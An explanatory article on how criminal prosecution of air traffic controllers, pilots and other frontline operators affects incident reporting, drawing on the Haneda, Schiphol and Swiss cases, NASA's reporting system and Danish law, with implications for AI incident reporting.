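# Criminal prosecution of frontline operators and its effect on AI incident reporting

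## Safety investigation, criminal law and the decision to report

Frontline operators are the people running or supervising a system when something goes wrong, such as air traffic controllers, nurses, train drivers or employees overseeing an AI system. After a serious accident, many countries allow prosecutors to charge them with a crime, usually some form of negligence. This is contentious because safety work in aviation, medicine and transport relies on the same people for incident reports, which describe accidents, errors and near misses to an employer, a regulator or a reporting body. Someone who expects a charge has a reason to say less. Lawmakers are now setting up reporting for AI incidents too, where the best witness is often the person whose job was to catch the system's mistakes.

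Prosecution of this kind is not rare. *The Criminalization of Human Error*, a chapter of the safety scholar Sidney Dekker's book *Just Culture* (O'Reilly), lists nine places where it has followed aviation accidents and incidents, including Italy, France, Taiwan and the United States. In Russia, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation immediately after a 2007 business jet crash as a "routine practice", according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025).

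### One collision, two inquiries

On 2 January 2024 a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 struck a coast guard turboprop standing on the runway while landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport. Five of the six people in the turboprop died, and all 379 on the airliner got out. The Japan Transport Safety Board sent investigators that day to begin a safety investigation, which aims to find causes and prevent recurrence. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) expressly rules out apportioning blame or liability. Tokyo police opened a separate inquiry into possible professional negligence and, according to the German broadcaster DW, planned to interview the people involved.

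The controller's recorded instruction to the coast guard crew was "Number one, taxi to holding point C5", which told them to stop short of the runway. "Number one" meant that the aircraft was first in the departure order. The captain, the only survivor on board, remembered hearing "line up and wait", the phrase that permits an aircraft to enter the runway. Going ahead of the queue did not surprise him, because he was carrying earthquake relief supplies and assumed that the tower was giving him priority. The controller had looked at the flight plan and concluded that a supply flight did not need priority. Investigators could learn what the captain and the controller had been thinking only by asking them, because no recorder had captured it.

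The captain also said he wanted to hurry, partly because he was thinking about how his crew would get home afterwards. A safety investigator can use that remark to look into scheduling and workload, but a prosecutor can use it as evidence of carelessness, since a negligence case depends largely on what the accused knew and paid attention to. A franker interview is more useful to both of them.

Much the same holds for the tower. FlightGlobal reported from the board's findings that a runway conflict warning was active for one minute and eight seconds before the impact. The warning had no sound, the airport had no procedure for responding to it, and controllers found the system "difficult to rely on" because it often gave nuisance warnings. No one in the tower recalled seeing the alert, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and the runway controller was handling five aircraft and watching two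 more. This could be described as a controller missing a minute-long warning or as controllers learning to ignore an unreliable system, but only the second description leads to a repair. Japan has since told ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that it has strengthened the runway alerts at its major airports.

Japanese aviation unions objected to the police inquiry at once. The secretary general of JFAS, their safety federation, told Japan Press Weekly (2024), a Communist Party newspaper, that people who fear a criminal investigation "can't talk freely about what happens". The unions have an interest in protecting their members, but UNAFEI (2015), a UN institute that trains criminal justice officials, described the same worry among Japan's safety investigators. They speak of a "chilling effect", meaning that fear of the consequences reduces reporting or candour, even among people who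 are never charged. UNAFEI also noted that Japanese police must investigate where criminal negligence may have occurred, and that they have the staff for large inquiries. A memorandum between the police and the safety investigators coordinates their work without giving either priority.

### Degrees of fault and kinds of sanction

What a prosecutor must prove depends on the offence, and countries draw the boundaries between grades of fault differently. Suppose an air traffic controller fails to act on a runway warning. She is guilty of ordinary negligence if a reasonably careful controller would have noticed it, whether or not she realised the danger. Gross negligence is a departure from reasonable care serious enough to attract criminal or exceptional sanctions, which might apply if she had left her desk with aircraft on approach. Recklessness normally requires awareness, meaning that she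 saw the warning, understood that a collision was possible and carried on. Some offences require little or no proof of fault. Under strict liability, which covers speeding in many countries, the prosecutor has to prove only that the prohibited thing happened, though milder versions allow the accused a defence if she proves that she took all due care.

Switzerland punishes ordinary negligence in traffic of every kind, including air traffic. Article 237 of its criminal code, reprinted in EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), covers anyone who obstructs or endangers public traffic and so puts life and limb in danger, even if nobody is hurt. The maximum sentence is three years in prison for both the negligent offence and the basic wilful one, but a wilful offender who endangers many people can get ten. Italy has a specific crime of causing an "air disaster". Dekker mentions two airline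 pilots who received ten-year sentences there after a crash that killed 19 people.

Operators may fear other consequences besides criminal punishment. In a civil claim the injured person seeks compensation, which an employer or insurer often ends up paying. A licensing authority can suspend or withdraw permission to work, and an employer can reassign, discipline or dismiss. One error can lead to several of these sanctions. In 2010 Japan's Supreme Court upheld, by four votes to one, the convictions of two air traffic controllers over a 2001 near miss that had injured about 100 people aboard a jetliner. *Making the skies safe for air travel* (The Japan Times, 2010) explains that their prison sentences were suspended, but the convictions meant dismissal under the public service law. Even the majority judges thought that the two should not bear sole responsibility. A promise of no prosecution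 may therefore not protect someone who reports an error from the most likely loss, that of their job.

### Just culture and the protection of reports

Aviation's usual answer to this is "just culture". EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, defines it as a culture that does not punish operators for acts and decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. EU aviation law has a near-identical definition. Just culture protects operators less than "no blame" does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older industrial disasters, uses "no blame" for organisations that investigate failures to improve the system and do not treat individual blame as the main remedy. Taken literally, no blame would protect a controller who came to work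 drunk, while just culture would not.

It is hard to decide where gross negligence begins, and someone has to do so after the event, knowing the outcome. A Dutch case in EUROCONTROL's magazine illustrates how that line can move. In 2019 a private pilot flew a straight-in approach at an airfield without air traffic control and narrowly missed an aircraft carrying a student and instructor. The public prosecutor at first thought this a clear case of gross negligence. The pilot then apologised to the other pilot and arranged an instruction flight to help restore his confidence. The prosecutor offered to dismiss the case if the pilot who had made the approach gave a talk at his flying club about what he had learned. Pilots who denied responsibility for their own incidents did not get such an offer. The scheme covered a few private pilots and is no evidence about fatal accidents, but it shows a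 prosecutor preferring a frank account to a fine.

An employer's just culture policy also does not bind the state. A hospital or an air traffic service can promise not to punish honest errors, but where ordinary negligence is a crime, as under Article 237, a prosecutor may still charge staff for those errors.

For that reason, reporting systems often add legal protections, which are easy to confuse. Confidentiality keeps the reporter's name from others, though EUROCONTROL's version makes an exception where the law requires disclosure. Use protection prevents prosecutors from using the report as evidence against the person who made it, but they can still build a case from other material. Immunity from prosecution means that nobody may charge the person for the reported conduct, usually with exceptions such as deliberate harm.

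The Haneda captain's case shows how confidentiality, use protection and immunity differ. Confidentiality would do little for him, because he was the only survivor of the coast guard crew and the collision was on the evening news. Use protection would keep his remark about hurrying out of court, but prosecutors could still use the radio recordings and the radar track, which might be enough. Immunity would end the case against him, along with any chance for the families of his five crew members to see a court examine his conduct. The pilots' association ALPA Japan (2024) wanted the safety inquiry kept separate from any procedure that assigns blame. JFAS's *Urgent Statement for the accident on 010224* (2024), published the day after the collision, called it unacceptable to use safety findings as trial evidence. On the federation's reading, ICAO's rules allow that only where there is clear evidence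 of a crime, so it was asking for something like use protection with an exception. Blanket immunity has less support. Even the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation non-profit, considers it unrealistic to expect that accidents will bring no civil or criminal proceedings, according to AIN.

### A model of the choice to report

Suppose an operator has made an error that nobody else noticed. If she reports it she gains some benefit B, perhaps the knowledge that someone will fix the hazard. She also runs a chance r of a punishment that costs her L, so reporting is worth B − r × L. If she keeps quiet, there is a chance q that somebody finds out and a further chance s that punishment follows, so silence is worth −q × s × L. She reports when the first amount is larger, which rearranges to:

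B > (r − q × s) × L

Let B be 1 and L be 100. These numbers, like the percentages below, are only illustrative.

| Case | r | q | s | (r − q × s) × L | Result when B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3% | 20% | 5% | 2 | Silence |
| Reporting becomes safer | 1% | 20% | 5% | 0 | Report |
| Concealment becomes riskier | 3% | 20% | 15% | 0 | Report |

At the starting point, a 3% risk from reporting is enough to keep her quiet, because silence carries a risk of only 1% (a fifth of 5%). Cutting r to 1% or raising s to 15% would lead her to report. The break-even points are 2% for r and 10% for s. Immunity and use protection lower r, penalties for covering up raise s, and audits or automatic logging raise q. A government that dislikes shielding operators can therefore get more reports by making concealment riskier than disclosure.

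The effect of harsher punishment depends on whether r or q × s is larger. At the starting values r is larger, so doubling L makes silence more attractive. If q × s were larger, doubling L would push the operator further towards reporting. Punishment can therefore suppress reports in one workplace but not in another.

After a collision like Haneda's, q for the event itself is 100%, so no one has to decide whether to report it. The operator can still withhold what he believed and why, and q for that information is close to zero. Under the formula, he therefore gains most by withholding the information that the recorders cannot supply. Yet the captain's haste is in the published report. He may not have thought it damaging, or he may have cared more about explaining what had happened to his crew.

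The model leaves out several influences on reporting. Many operators report because they regard it as part of the job, and some have a legal duty to, which adds a penalty for silence. Trust also matters, because r is the operator's guess, and one well-publicised trial can raise it for thousands of colleagues whose true risk has barely changed. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on research into psychological safety, also count social sanction among the things that stop people from admitting mistakes, and no statute removes that. The formula uses the same L on both sides, although the penalty for a concealed error is often heavier, and it omits the colleague whom a report may expose.

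### Operators who supervise automation

All of this becomes harder when the operator's task is to watch a machine. People monitor a system less closely when it usually works without help, a decline called automation complacency. Kroll and colleagues, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work, argue that people generally make ineffective backups for automation because someone who is not in active control becomes complacent and loses track of the situation. The Haneda warning system had a similar effect for a different reason. It went off too often, so people stopped expecting to act on it.

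A vehicle operator's duty depends on the kind of automation. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but the human remains the driver and must watch the road. Automated driving takes over the whole task, at least under set conditions, so the person inside may stop watching. Test vehicles fall between the two because the company is testing an automated system but employs a safety driver to monitor it as if it were driver assistance. Uber did this with the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

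Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human with limited control absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The main historical example in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically, and newspapers and official reports dwelt on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. A relief valve had also jammed open, and managers had known about a troublesome pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

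Kroll and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not have, and the blame goes to the nurse whose job is now to check the chatbot. They argue that companies invite this by placing a human "in the loop" instead of examining whether the tool suits the work.

Some operators really are at fault. Elish grants that the Three Mile Island operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to accounts that stop there. Her definition also depends on limited control, so it does not cover an operator who had the time, information and means to intervene but was not paying attention. A safety driver's whole job is to watch. If every lapse counts as a failure of the system, the driver has less reason to watch, and a victim's family learns that nobody present was responsible. The company and the operator can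 both be to blame, since a company can design a bad job and an employee can still do it disgracefully.

Investigators sometimes try to separate these cases with a substitution test, asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same position. Most people's attention drifts after enough uneventful hours of monitoring an automated system, which is known as automation complacency. The test therefore tends to excuse an operator whose mind wandered and directs attention to whoever designed a job that required unbroken vigilance. It is much less likely to excuse an operator who did something most colleagues would have refused to do.

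## Air traffic controllers convicted after near-collisions in the Netherlands and Switzerland

At 10:32 on 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 with 138 people on board began its take-off from runway 24 at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport while a tug was pulling a KLM Boeing 747 across the same runway. The pilots saw the 747 through the mist and stopped before reaching it. Nobody was hurt, but Dutch prosecutors charged three control tower staff, and over the next few years controllers reported far fewer errors. According to LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organisation, the case is still one of the few in which an air traffic service could show in numbers how a prosecution affected its reporting.

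### A tower that could not see the runway

The controllers at Schiphol work about 285 feet above the ground, and that morning the cloud began at 100 feet. They could not see the runways or taxiways, so they relied on radar screens, the radio and the panel for the stop bars, which are rows of lights that hold traffic short of a runway until a controller switches them off. A trainee had taken charge of runway 24 after a change of runways at about 10:18. He had 120 hours of on-the-job training at Schiphol, and his coach was also the tower supervisor. An assistant controller talked to ground vehicles on a separate radio channel.

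According to the Dutch Transport Safety Board's *Final Report 98-85/S-14*, published in January 2001, the misunderstanding started with a radio call. The driver of the van escorting the 747 asked to cross at exit 2 but did not say which side of the runway he was on or where he was going, and the procedures did not require him to. The assistant assumed, for no particular reason, that he was on the west side and heading east to a parking area called the S-apron. He was actually leaving the S-apron and heading west. She passed her assumption on to the trainee.

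The trainee therefore tried to switch off the west stop bar, while the driver was waiting at the east one and kept reporting that it was still lit. Everyone had reason to suspect the equipment because of how the panel was arranged. Its main part was laid out as a map of the airport, but the stop bars at exit 2 were built later and their buttons did not fit on the map, so engineers put them on a separate panel with printed labels. Nobody had reassigned the panels after the runway change, so the trainee's first press did nothing. With his coach's consent, he eventually switched off the bars on both sides.

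This had taken about two minutes, and the controller had to get the Delta flight moving before the next arrival came within three nautical miles. The ground radar showed something just east of the runway at exit 2, where he expected the 747 to be once it had crossed, but the 747 had not yet set off. The stop-bar lights changed from green back to red, which happens when a vehicle has passed but also automatically after about a minute. He turned to the assistant for confirmation, heard her talking to the driver and assumed the driver was reporting the runway clear, but the driver was telling her that he was starting to cross.

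She had her back to the trainee because she was looking for the 747 on a neighbour's radar screen. Her own position had only a text screen, and the neighbour had set his display to end at about exit 2. The coach was discussing who should control which part of the panel and probably missed the take-off clearance.

Schiphol did not record its ground radar, so five days after the near-collision the investigators reconstructed the scene with an identical van and another 747. They asked the staff to set the screens as they remembered them, and had the trainee direct the van and aircraft to where he thought he had seen the original tow. As with the Haneda captain, the best evidence of what he had believed came from his own memory, and he gave that evidence to the investigators about two years before the prosecutor charged him.

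### Recommendations for the system, charges for the staff

LVNL's internal investigators had published their report in March 1999. They made 23 recommendations, all about matters such as design, staffing, coaching and handovers, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety library. The safety board added nine more. It wanted the airport and LVNL to redesign the stop-bar panels, give assistants a radar screen, use a checklist when changing runways and stop giving supervisors extra duties.

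Some of the causes predated that morning. The airport had built the S-apron for aircraft that would taxi in and out under their own power. In 1997 it began parking aircraft there temporarily, which meant frequent tows across runway 24, but it did not install the warnings that tower staff had at the usual towing crossings. LVNL was short of tower controllers and had let the trainee skip the ground controller stage.

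The board still faulted the assistant for not asking the driver to clarify his request, the trainee for clearing the take-off without positive confirmation that the runway was empty, and the coach for failing to supervise the tower adequately. A reader could take these findings in the safety report as evidence of ordinary negligence.

The prosecutor charged the coach, the trainee and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a way that was or could be dangerous. The offence, now Article 5.3 of the Dutch Aviation Act, requires neither an injury nor gross negligence. In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about 450 US dollars each, with 20 days in jail as the alternative. Both appealed, and the prosecutor appealed against the acquittal. Three judges heard the case in September 2002 after a visit to the tower. They found all three guilty but imposed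 no punishment.

The Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium*, about a meeting in 2024, gives the number of defendants as two in one passage and three in another. Three is correct. The lower number may come from the first trial, which ended in two fines.

The appeal court treated the case as an infringement, a lesser category of offence in which Dutch law presumes blame unless the defendant shows a complete absence of it. SKYbrary's entry suggests that a controller could have shown this only by being off duty. The three could not appeal again because they received no punishment. The judges accepted that the tower's equipment had been "less than optimal" and that the prosecution had deeply affected the defendants' lives. They also took into account that the prosecutor regarded the case as something of a test case.

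Explaining her reasons at the symposium, that prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, called the incident "a potential Tenerife", after the 1977 runway collision that killed 583 people. She also thought a criminal response was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out of whatever went wrong in its tower. In 2002 she had described a system in which the organisation, the inspectorate and the aviation police each did their part, leaving prosecutors with nothing to do. She still sees the case as the start of just culture in the Netherlands.

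LVNL thought that if prosecutors charged anyone, it should have been the organisation, which had trained the staff, arranged the buttons and written the procedures. That argument is strong for the panel and the staffing, because fining the trainee could not fix either. It is weaker for the clearance, which the trainee gave without waiting for the assistant's answer. The fines and recommendations did not end the confusion over towed aircraft. On 24 July 2004 another 747 was being towed across runway 24 when a Boeing 737 began its take-off, though this time the 737's pilots were ordered to stop. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid (2004), the safety board's successor, reported that controllers had believed the tow was waiting at a different runway.

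### What happened to the reports

People usually quote a 50% fall in reports from controllers. Julian Moxon of Flight International attributed the figure to EUROCONTROL and quoted LVNL's head as saying "We are still suffering because of it". The prosecutors' symposium report gives a similar figure, but for serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself. CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, from the trade body for air navigation services, gives yearly counts of reported occurrences caused by air traffic control.

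| Year | Reported occurrences | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Charges, about two years after the incident |
| 2001 | 36 | First trial, in August |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal judgment, in September |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

From 2000 to 2002 the count fell by 42%, less than half. The larger figure may be based on an earlier starting year or a different kind of report. CANSO's series has no counts for 1998 or 1999, so it cannot show whether 2000 was a normal year or whether reporting had already changed after the incident.

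The timing does fit the trial and the appeal, but the numbers are small enough for chance to matter. If the true rate had stayed at about 36 a year and reports had arrived independently, five yearly counts would vary this much roughly one time in twenty. The series also includes only reported incidents, so a fall could mean that controllers made fewer errors, perhaps because LVNL had fixed some of the faults its investigators found. A EUROCONTROL official told FlightGlobal that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported. On that estimate, even the 45 reports of 2000 were a small part of the total.

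The controllers' statements make it unlikely that reports fell because there were fewer errors. The symposium report quotes their refusal: "I'm not going to write myself a ticket". Investigators who walked into the control room heard someone shout a warning that the Gestapo was in the house. CANSO adds that staff reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less when LVNL investigated. *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Hans Houtman, 2009), a thesis based on interviews, repeats the point about comfortable incidents, citing LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen. Most of this evidence comes from LVNL or its staff, who had an interest in showing that the prosecution did harm. The case still seems likely to have cut reporting by about 40% for two or three years.

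The fines were small, which suggests that controllers feared being prosecuted more than being sentenced. In the model of the choice to report, L included nearly two years of court proceedings and the possibility of a criminal record.

The recovery is harder to explain. The count was back at 45 by 2004, but according to IVW, the Dutch transport inspectorate, the law that made occurrence reporting compulsory, and came with new protection for reporters, took effect only on 1 January 2007. The new rules therefore cannot have caused the recovery, though they may have helped sustain it. Perhaps controllers worried less once no further cases followed, or were encouraged by LVNL's campaign on their behalf.

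### The rules the Dutch agreed on

LVNL, the airline KLM and the professional associations spent years lobbying judges, police, inspectors and politicians. CANSO's guide says that everyone agreed the situation was bad for reporting, but officials answered that the law was the law. Some suggested that people who did not want to risk prosecution should find another occupation. The talks began to make progress after LVNL went to the press and members of parliament questioned ministers, which led to a special committee.

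In *Drawing the Line*, a paper annexed to Dutch parliamentary documents, the psychologist Patrick Hudson proposed wide-ranging immunity on the Danish model, combined with compulsory reporting. He also suggested that a body drawn equally from aviation and the prosecution service decide which behaviour was unacceptable. The Dutch did not adopt immunity. Prosecutors kept the power to charge but accepted limits on when to use it and what evidence they could bring. The current limits are in the Public Prosecution Service's *Instruction on the investigation and prosecution of civil aviation occurrences* (2020), which also applies EU Regulation 376/2014 on occurrence reporting.

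If the Schiphol trainee made the same mistake today and reported it, his report would go to an analysis bureau inside the transport inspectorate, which prosecutors cannot search. The bureau passes on a report only when it suspects intent or gross negligence. If prosecutors knew of an unintentional offence only through his report, they could not charge him or offer him a settlement, a payment that avoids a trial.

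Prosecutors would probably learn some other way about an airliner braking hard on a runway with 138 people aboard. They would then apply their general policy, which in principle allows prosecution only for accidents, serious incidents, serious danger or systematic violations, and only where intent or gross negligence was the cause. The instruction uses the EU regulation's definition of gross negligence, which is "a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. A trainee's misreading of a radar picture that matched what his colleague had told him would very likely not meet that definition.

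If the bureau did suspect gross negligence, the prosecutor could use the report to direct an investigation but not as evidence against the trainee. The instruction bases this on the European Court of Human Rights' 1996 Saunders judgment, which bars the state from using a compelled statement in a criminal case against the person who made it. The report counts as compelled because reporting is compulsory. The protection covers only the person who reports, so prosecutors could use the trainee's account as evidence against his coach or the assistant. With eleven people on duty in the tower, a controller could still have a reason to stay silent, to protect colleagues.

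LVNL's own investigation file has separate protection. After a compulsory report, prosecutors can demand data from a company's internal safety inquiry only if a judge of instruction, who oversees criminal investigations, authorises it. According to SKYbrary, this judge, with help from an industry panel, also decides whether a case may go ahead at all. The 2020 instruction gives the judge no such veto and leaves the decision to charge with the prosecutor.

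Prosecutors, the analysis bureau and people from the aviation sector meet four times a year to discuss actual cases, including borderline ones, and try to agree on what counts as gross negligence. In 2011 the prosecution service wrote to the aviation companies that Article 5.3, the offence in the Schiphol case, would be the last step in a prosecution, not the starting point. LVNL now contacts the prosecutors itself after a serious event and sends them its conclusions later. These arrangements do not give immunity, because a court can still order a prosecution after a formal complaint.

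According to LVNL's 2024 account, there had been no prosecutions in civil commercial aviation for more than ten years. That must exclude alcohol cases. *Reconciling Criminal Law Enforcement with Just Culture* (2023), by national aviation prosecutor Katja van Bijsterveldt and her policy adviser, Aco Verhaegh, identifies alcohol as the main factor in the criminal cases that Dutch prosecutors do bring against airline crews. Prosecutors hold back elsewhere in commercial aviation because they trust large organisations to manage safety and learn from their own incidents.

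They also defend the criminal investigation. Prosecutors must open one when they learn of an offence, though they may decide not to charge. An investigation can show that a suspect did little wrong, and victims and bereaved families need to have that explained to them. The two also write that a suspect's own account has been especially important in aviation cases, even though the suspect has the right to stay silent. That gives frank controllers some hope of leniency, but the prosecutor's decision may then depend on how well a controller explains his actions.

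Keeping reports away from prosecutors can also delay action on a known hazard, and van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh describe one example. A 77-year-old private pilot took off from a taxiway with two passengers and barely cleared an aircraft with 11 people on board. The analysis bureau received a report but saw no sign of gross negligence and did not pass it on, and the aviation authority saw no way to intervene. More than a year later, after a second report, this one about a dangerous landing, the bureau alerted the prosecutors. They offered to have an examiner assess his flying, but he gave up his licence instead.

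### Three Swiss convictions

Switzerland convicted three controllers within about a year, the third in March 2019, over incidents in which nobody was injured. In *Criminalizing Accidents and Incidents Threatens Aviation Safety*, Hassan Shahidi (2019), president of the Flight Safety Foundation, wrote that such cases could have a chilling effect on safety information, but he gave no figures on reporting. Two of the convictions were later overturned.

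On 15 March 2011 two Swiss International Air Lines jets began their take-offs on crossing runways at Zurich, and one stopped when its pilot realised that their paths met. The controller, Fabian Hummel, gives his own account in *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023). The accident investigators, who publish all their reports, released this one in 2012, and the prosecutor used it to bring charges in 2014. A district court acquitted Hummel in April 2016 and recommended that the airport and the air traffic service improve their systems. The prosecution filed a 40-page appeal, and in December 2018 the cantonal court in Zurich found him guilty of negligence.

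The Federal Court, the country's highest, accepted his appeal in October 2019 and told the cantonal court to revise its decision, which ended in his acquittal. The ruling was based mainly on how much danger the incident had created, so it did not establish that honest mistakes are exempt from criminal law. By then the airport and the air traffic service had made 21 changes, none of which required a conviction. The changes included a new system that warns of conflicting clearances and a ban on most daytime calibration flights, which had been taking place during the incident.

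Hummel lost his place in the tower two weeks after the incident and returned for his first training shift there ten years later, in April 2021. He recalls that while the prosecutor was deciding whether to charge him, he and his lawyer "did not want to reveal too much of our defence argument". The safety report had been out for some time, so their silence probably did not hinder the investigators. But a controller in the next incident would know that prosecutors could use the investigators' published findings to bring a charge.

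The conviction that stood was of a controller at the en-route centre, which handles aircraft between airports. In April 2013 a Ryanair Boeing 737 and an Air Portugal Airbus came too close to each other south-east of Zurich. The federal prosecutor took the case because one of the airline crews was also under investigation, and fined the controller 20,000 Swiss francs. The controller appealed. To understand the technical parts of the safety investigators' report, the single judge at the trial questioned the head of their aviation branch, whose work was meant to be separate from blame. The judge imposed a fine and two years' probation, and in June 2019 the Federal Court upheld the verdict but reduced the fine.

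In the third case, an airliner and a light aircraft nearly collided near Zurich in August 2012. The controller was convicted in March 2019 but acquitted by a higher court in Zurich in 2021.

Hummel and his co-author Marc Baumgartner, also a controller, do not explain why the Swiss prosecutors pursued these cases. Part of the explanation is that Article 237 requires only ordinary negligence. A public report that describes a controller's error and a narrow escape contains most of what such a charge requires. The Dutch offence was similarly broad in 1998 and still is, but the policy on using it has changed.

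After the en-route conviction, international associations of controllers, pilots and air traffic services wrote to the Swiss ministers of justice and transport, and Swiss aviation organisations formed a group to lobby parliament. The controllers' federation arranged training where the Dutch aviation prosecutor explained the Dutch system to Swiss prosecutors. In December 2022 the Swiss government answered parliament with a report on "error culture" that favoured separate rules for each industry over a general rule covering hospitals, nuclear plants and transport. LVNL wrote in July 2024 that Belgium had already changed its law and that a Swiss parliamentary initiative, which was still a proposal, had drawn on Dutch documents.

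## Aviation reporting systems that protect the reporter

The Dutch agreed on limits to prosecution after a trial had frightened their controllers, whereas the American system for protecting reports came out of a crash that a more widely shared report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in northern Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Several weeks earlier, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an identical clearance and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. They discovered this after landing and told their company, which issued a cautionary notice, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

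### Why NASA receives the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this to distrust of an agency that also punished people for breaking its rules. The FAA had run a near-miss scheme from 1968 to 1971 that offered reporters immunity, but it withdrew the offer after about a year. It then received so few reports that it ended the scheme. Some people who had supplied near-miss data also believed the FAA had manipulated it or left parts out.

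The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. NASA's researchers designed the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, according to *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter. It began operating on 15 April 1976. Eisenbraun writes that reports then rose about tenfold, a figure from the head of the controllers' union, who was defending the system before Congress. The FAA had already offered to waive discipline in 1975, so the waiver alone probably does not explain the rise. It seems to have mattered that reports now went to NASA instead of the FAA.

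Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which a NASA analyst may use to call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Staff also delete anything in the account that could identify the reporter or other people involved. The reporter then has the only proof of who wrote the report. According to the FAA's current policy circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

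The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to enforce its flight rules. This use protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA staff check each new report for both. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. Staff do not remove the names from these reports, and NASA asks people not to submit them.

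### The penalty waiver and the attempt to end it

Barring the FAA from using a pilot's report as evidence does not help her if somebody else saw the mistake. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude and a controller notices on radar. The FAA can use the controller's evidence to find that she broke the rules. If she has also reported the error to NASA, she can produce the strip NASA returned to her as proof, and the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence. She must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years. This waiver of penalties does not apply to crimes, accidents or cases that show she is not competent to fly.

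In the model of the choice to report, this protection works like insurance. She gains nothing from the strip if the FAA never hears about her error, but it saves her licence if the FAA does. The protection is much narrower than immunity from prosecution because it covers only the FAA's penalties. The FAA can still record the violation, which would leave her without a waiver for the next five years.

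Until 1979, the waiver protected everyone involved in an incident as long as someone had filed a timely report. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and it dropped the case if one did. In March 1979, FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only the anonymity. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another", he said. He objected that people who broke the rules in full public view could escape punishment by filling in a form. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

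Bond also said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and could not take another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. He argued that the FAA already knew about most of the hazards in the reports. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the agency, replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time, and another 40% because of faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. By Burton's figures, the waiver itself was to blame for about a third of the halted cases.

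The compromise limited the waiver to the person who files, shifted the burden of proof to that person and excluded anyone with an earlier violation (later, only violations in the past five years counted). Investigators could still finish cases in which they could not punish anyone. Eisenbraun expected fewer candid reports from people who had already used up their protection. The number of reports still grew, from about 400 a month when ASRS began to 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the charter-flight safety group ACSF, gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025. These totals are a poor measure of candour, because reporters can now file online and organisations can send NASA copies of their internal reports, but they do show that a reporting system can keep working under a narrower waiver.

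Some early reports led to fixes. On a dark night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then gave him a heading. Worried about the terrain, the pilot asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the local procedures. A similar hazard had destroyed TWA 514. However, an advisory committee concluded in 1979 that ASRS had not yet caused significant changes in the organisation of the aviation system.

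The FAA is still adding protections. In October 2026, it issued an order covering certain safety information that industry groups share (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### Denmark before and after the 2001 law

Danish pilots used to send flight occurrence reports to their airlines and the aviation authority with no protection from the press or prosecutors. In 1997 the authority had to disclose reports under the freedom of information act. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by the authority's director of quality and analysis.

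Publicity caused the fall, since Christensen does not mention anyone being charged. Confidentiality seems to matter even where prosecution is unlikely. The fall may also have been partly a protest by airlines, which had their own reasons for keeping reports out of the newspapers.

Danish air traffic controllers also feared punishment. They were not reporting cases where aircraft came too close together, particularly if they were partly at fault, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). That article draws on one by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service. A parliamentary committee heard from the regulator, Naviair and the professional associations. In 2001 parliament unanimously passed a law that made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive.

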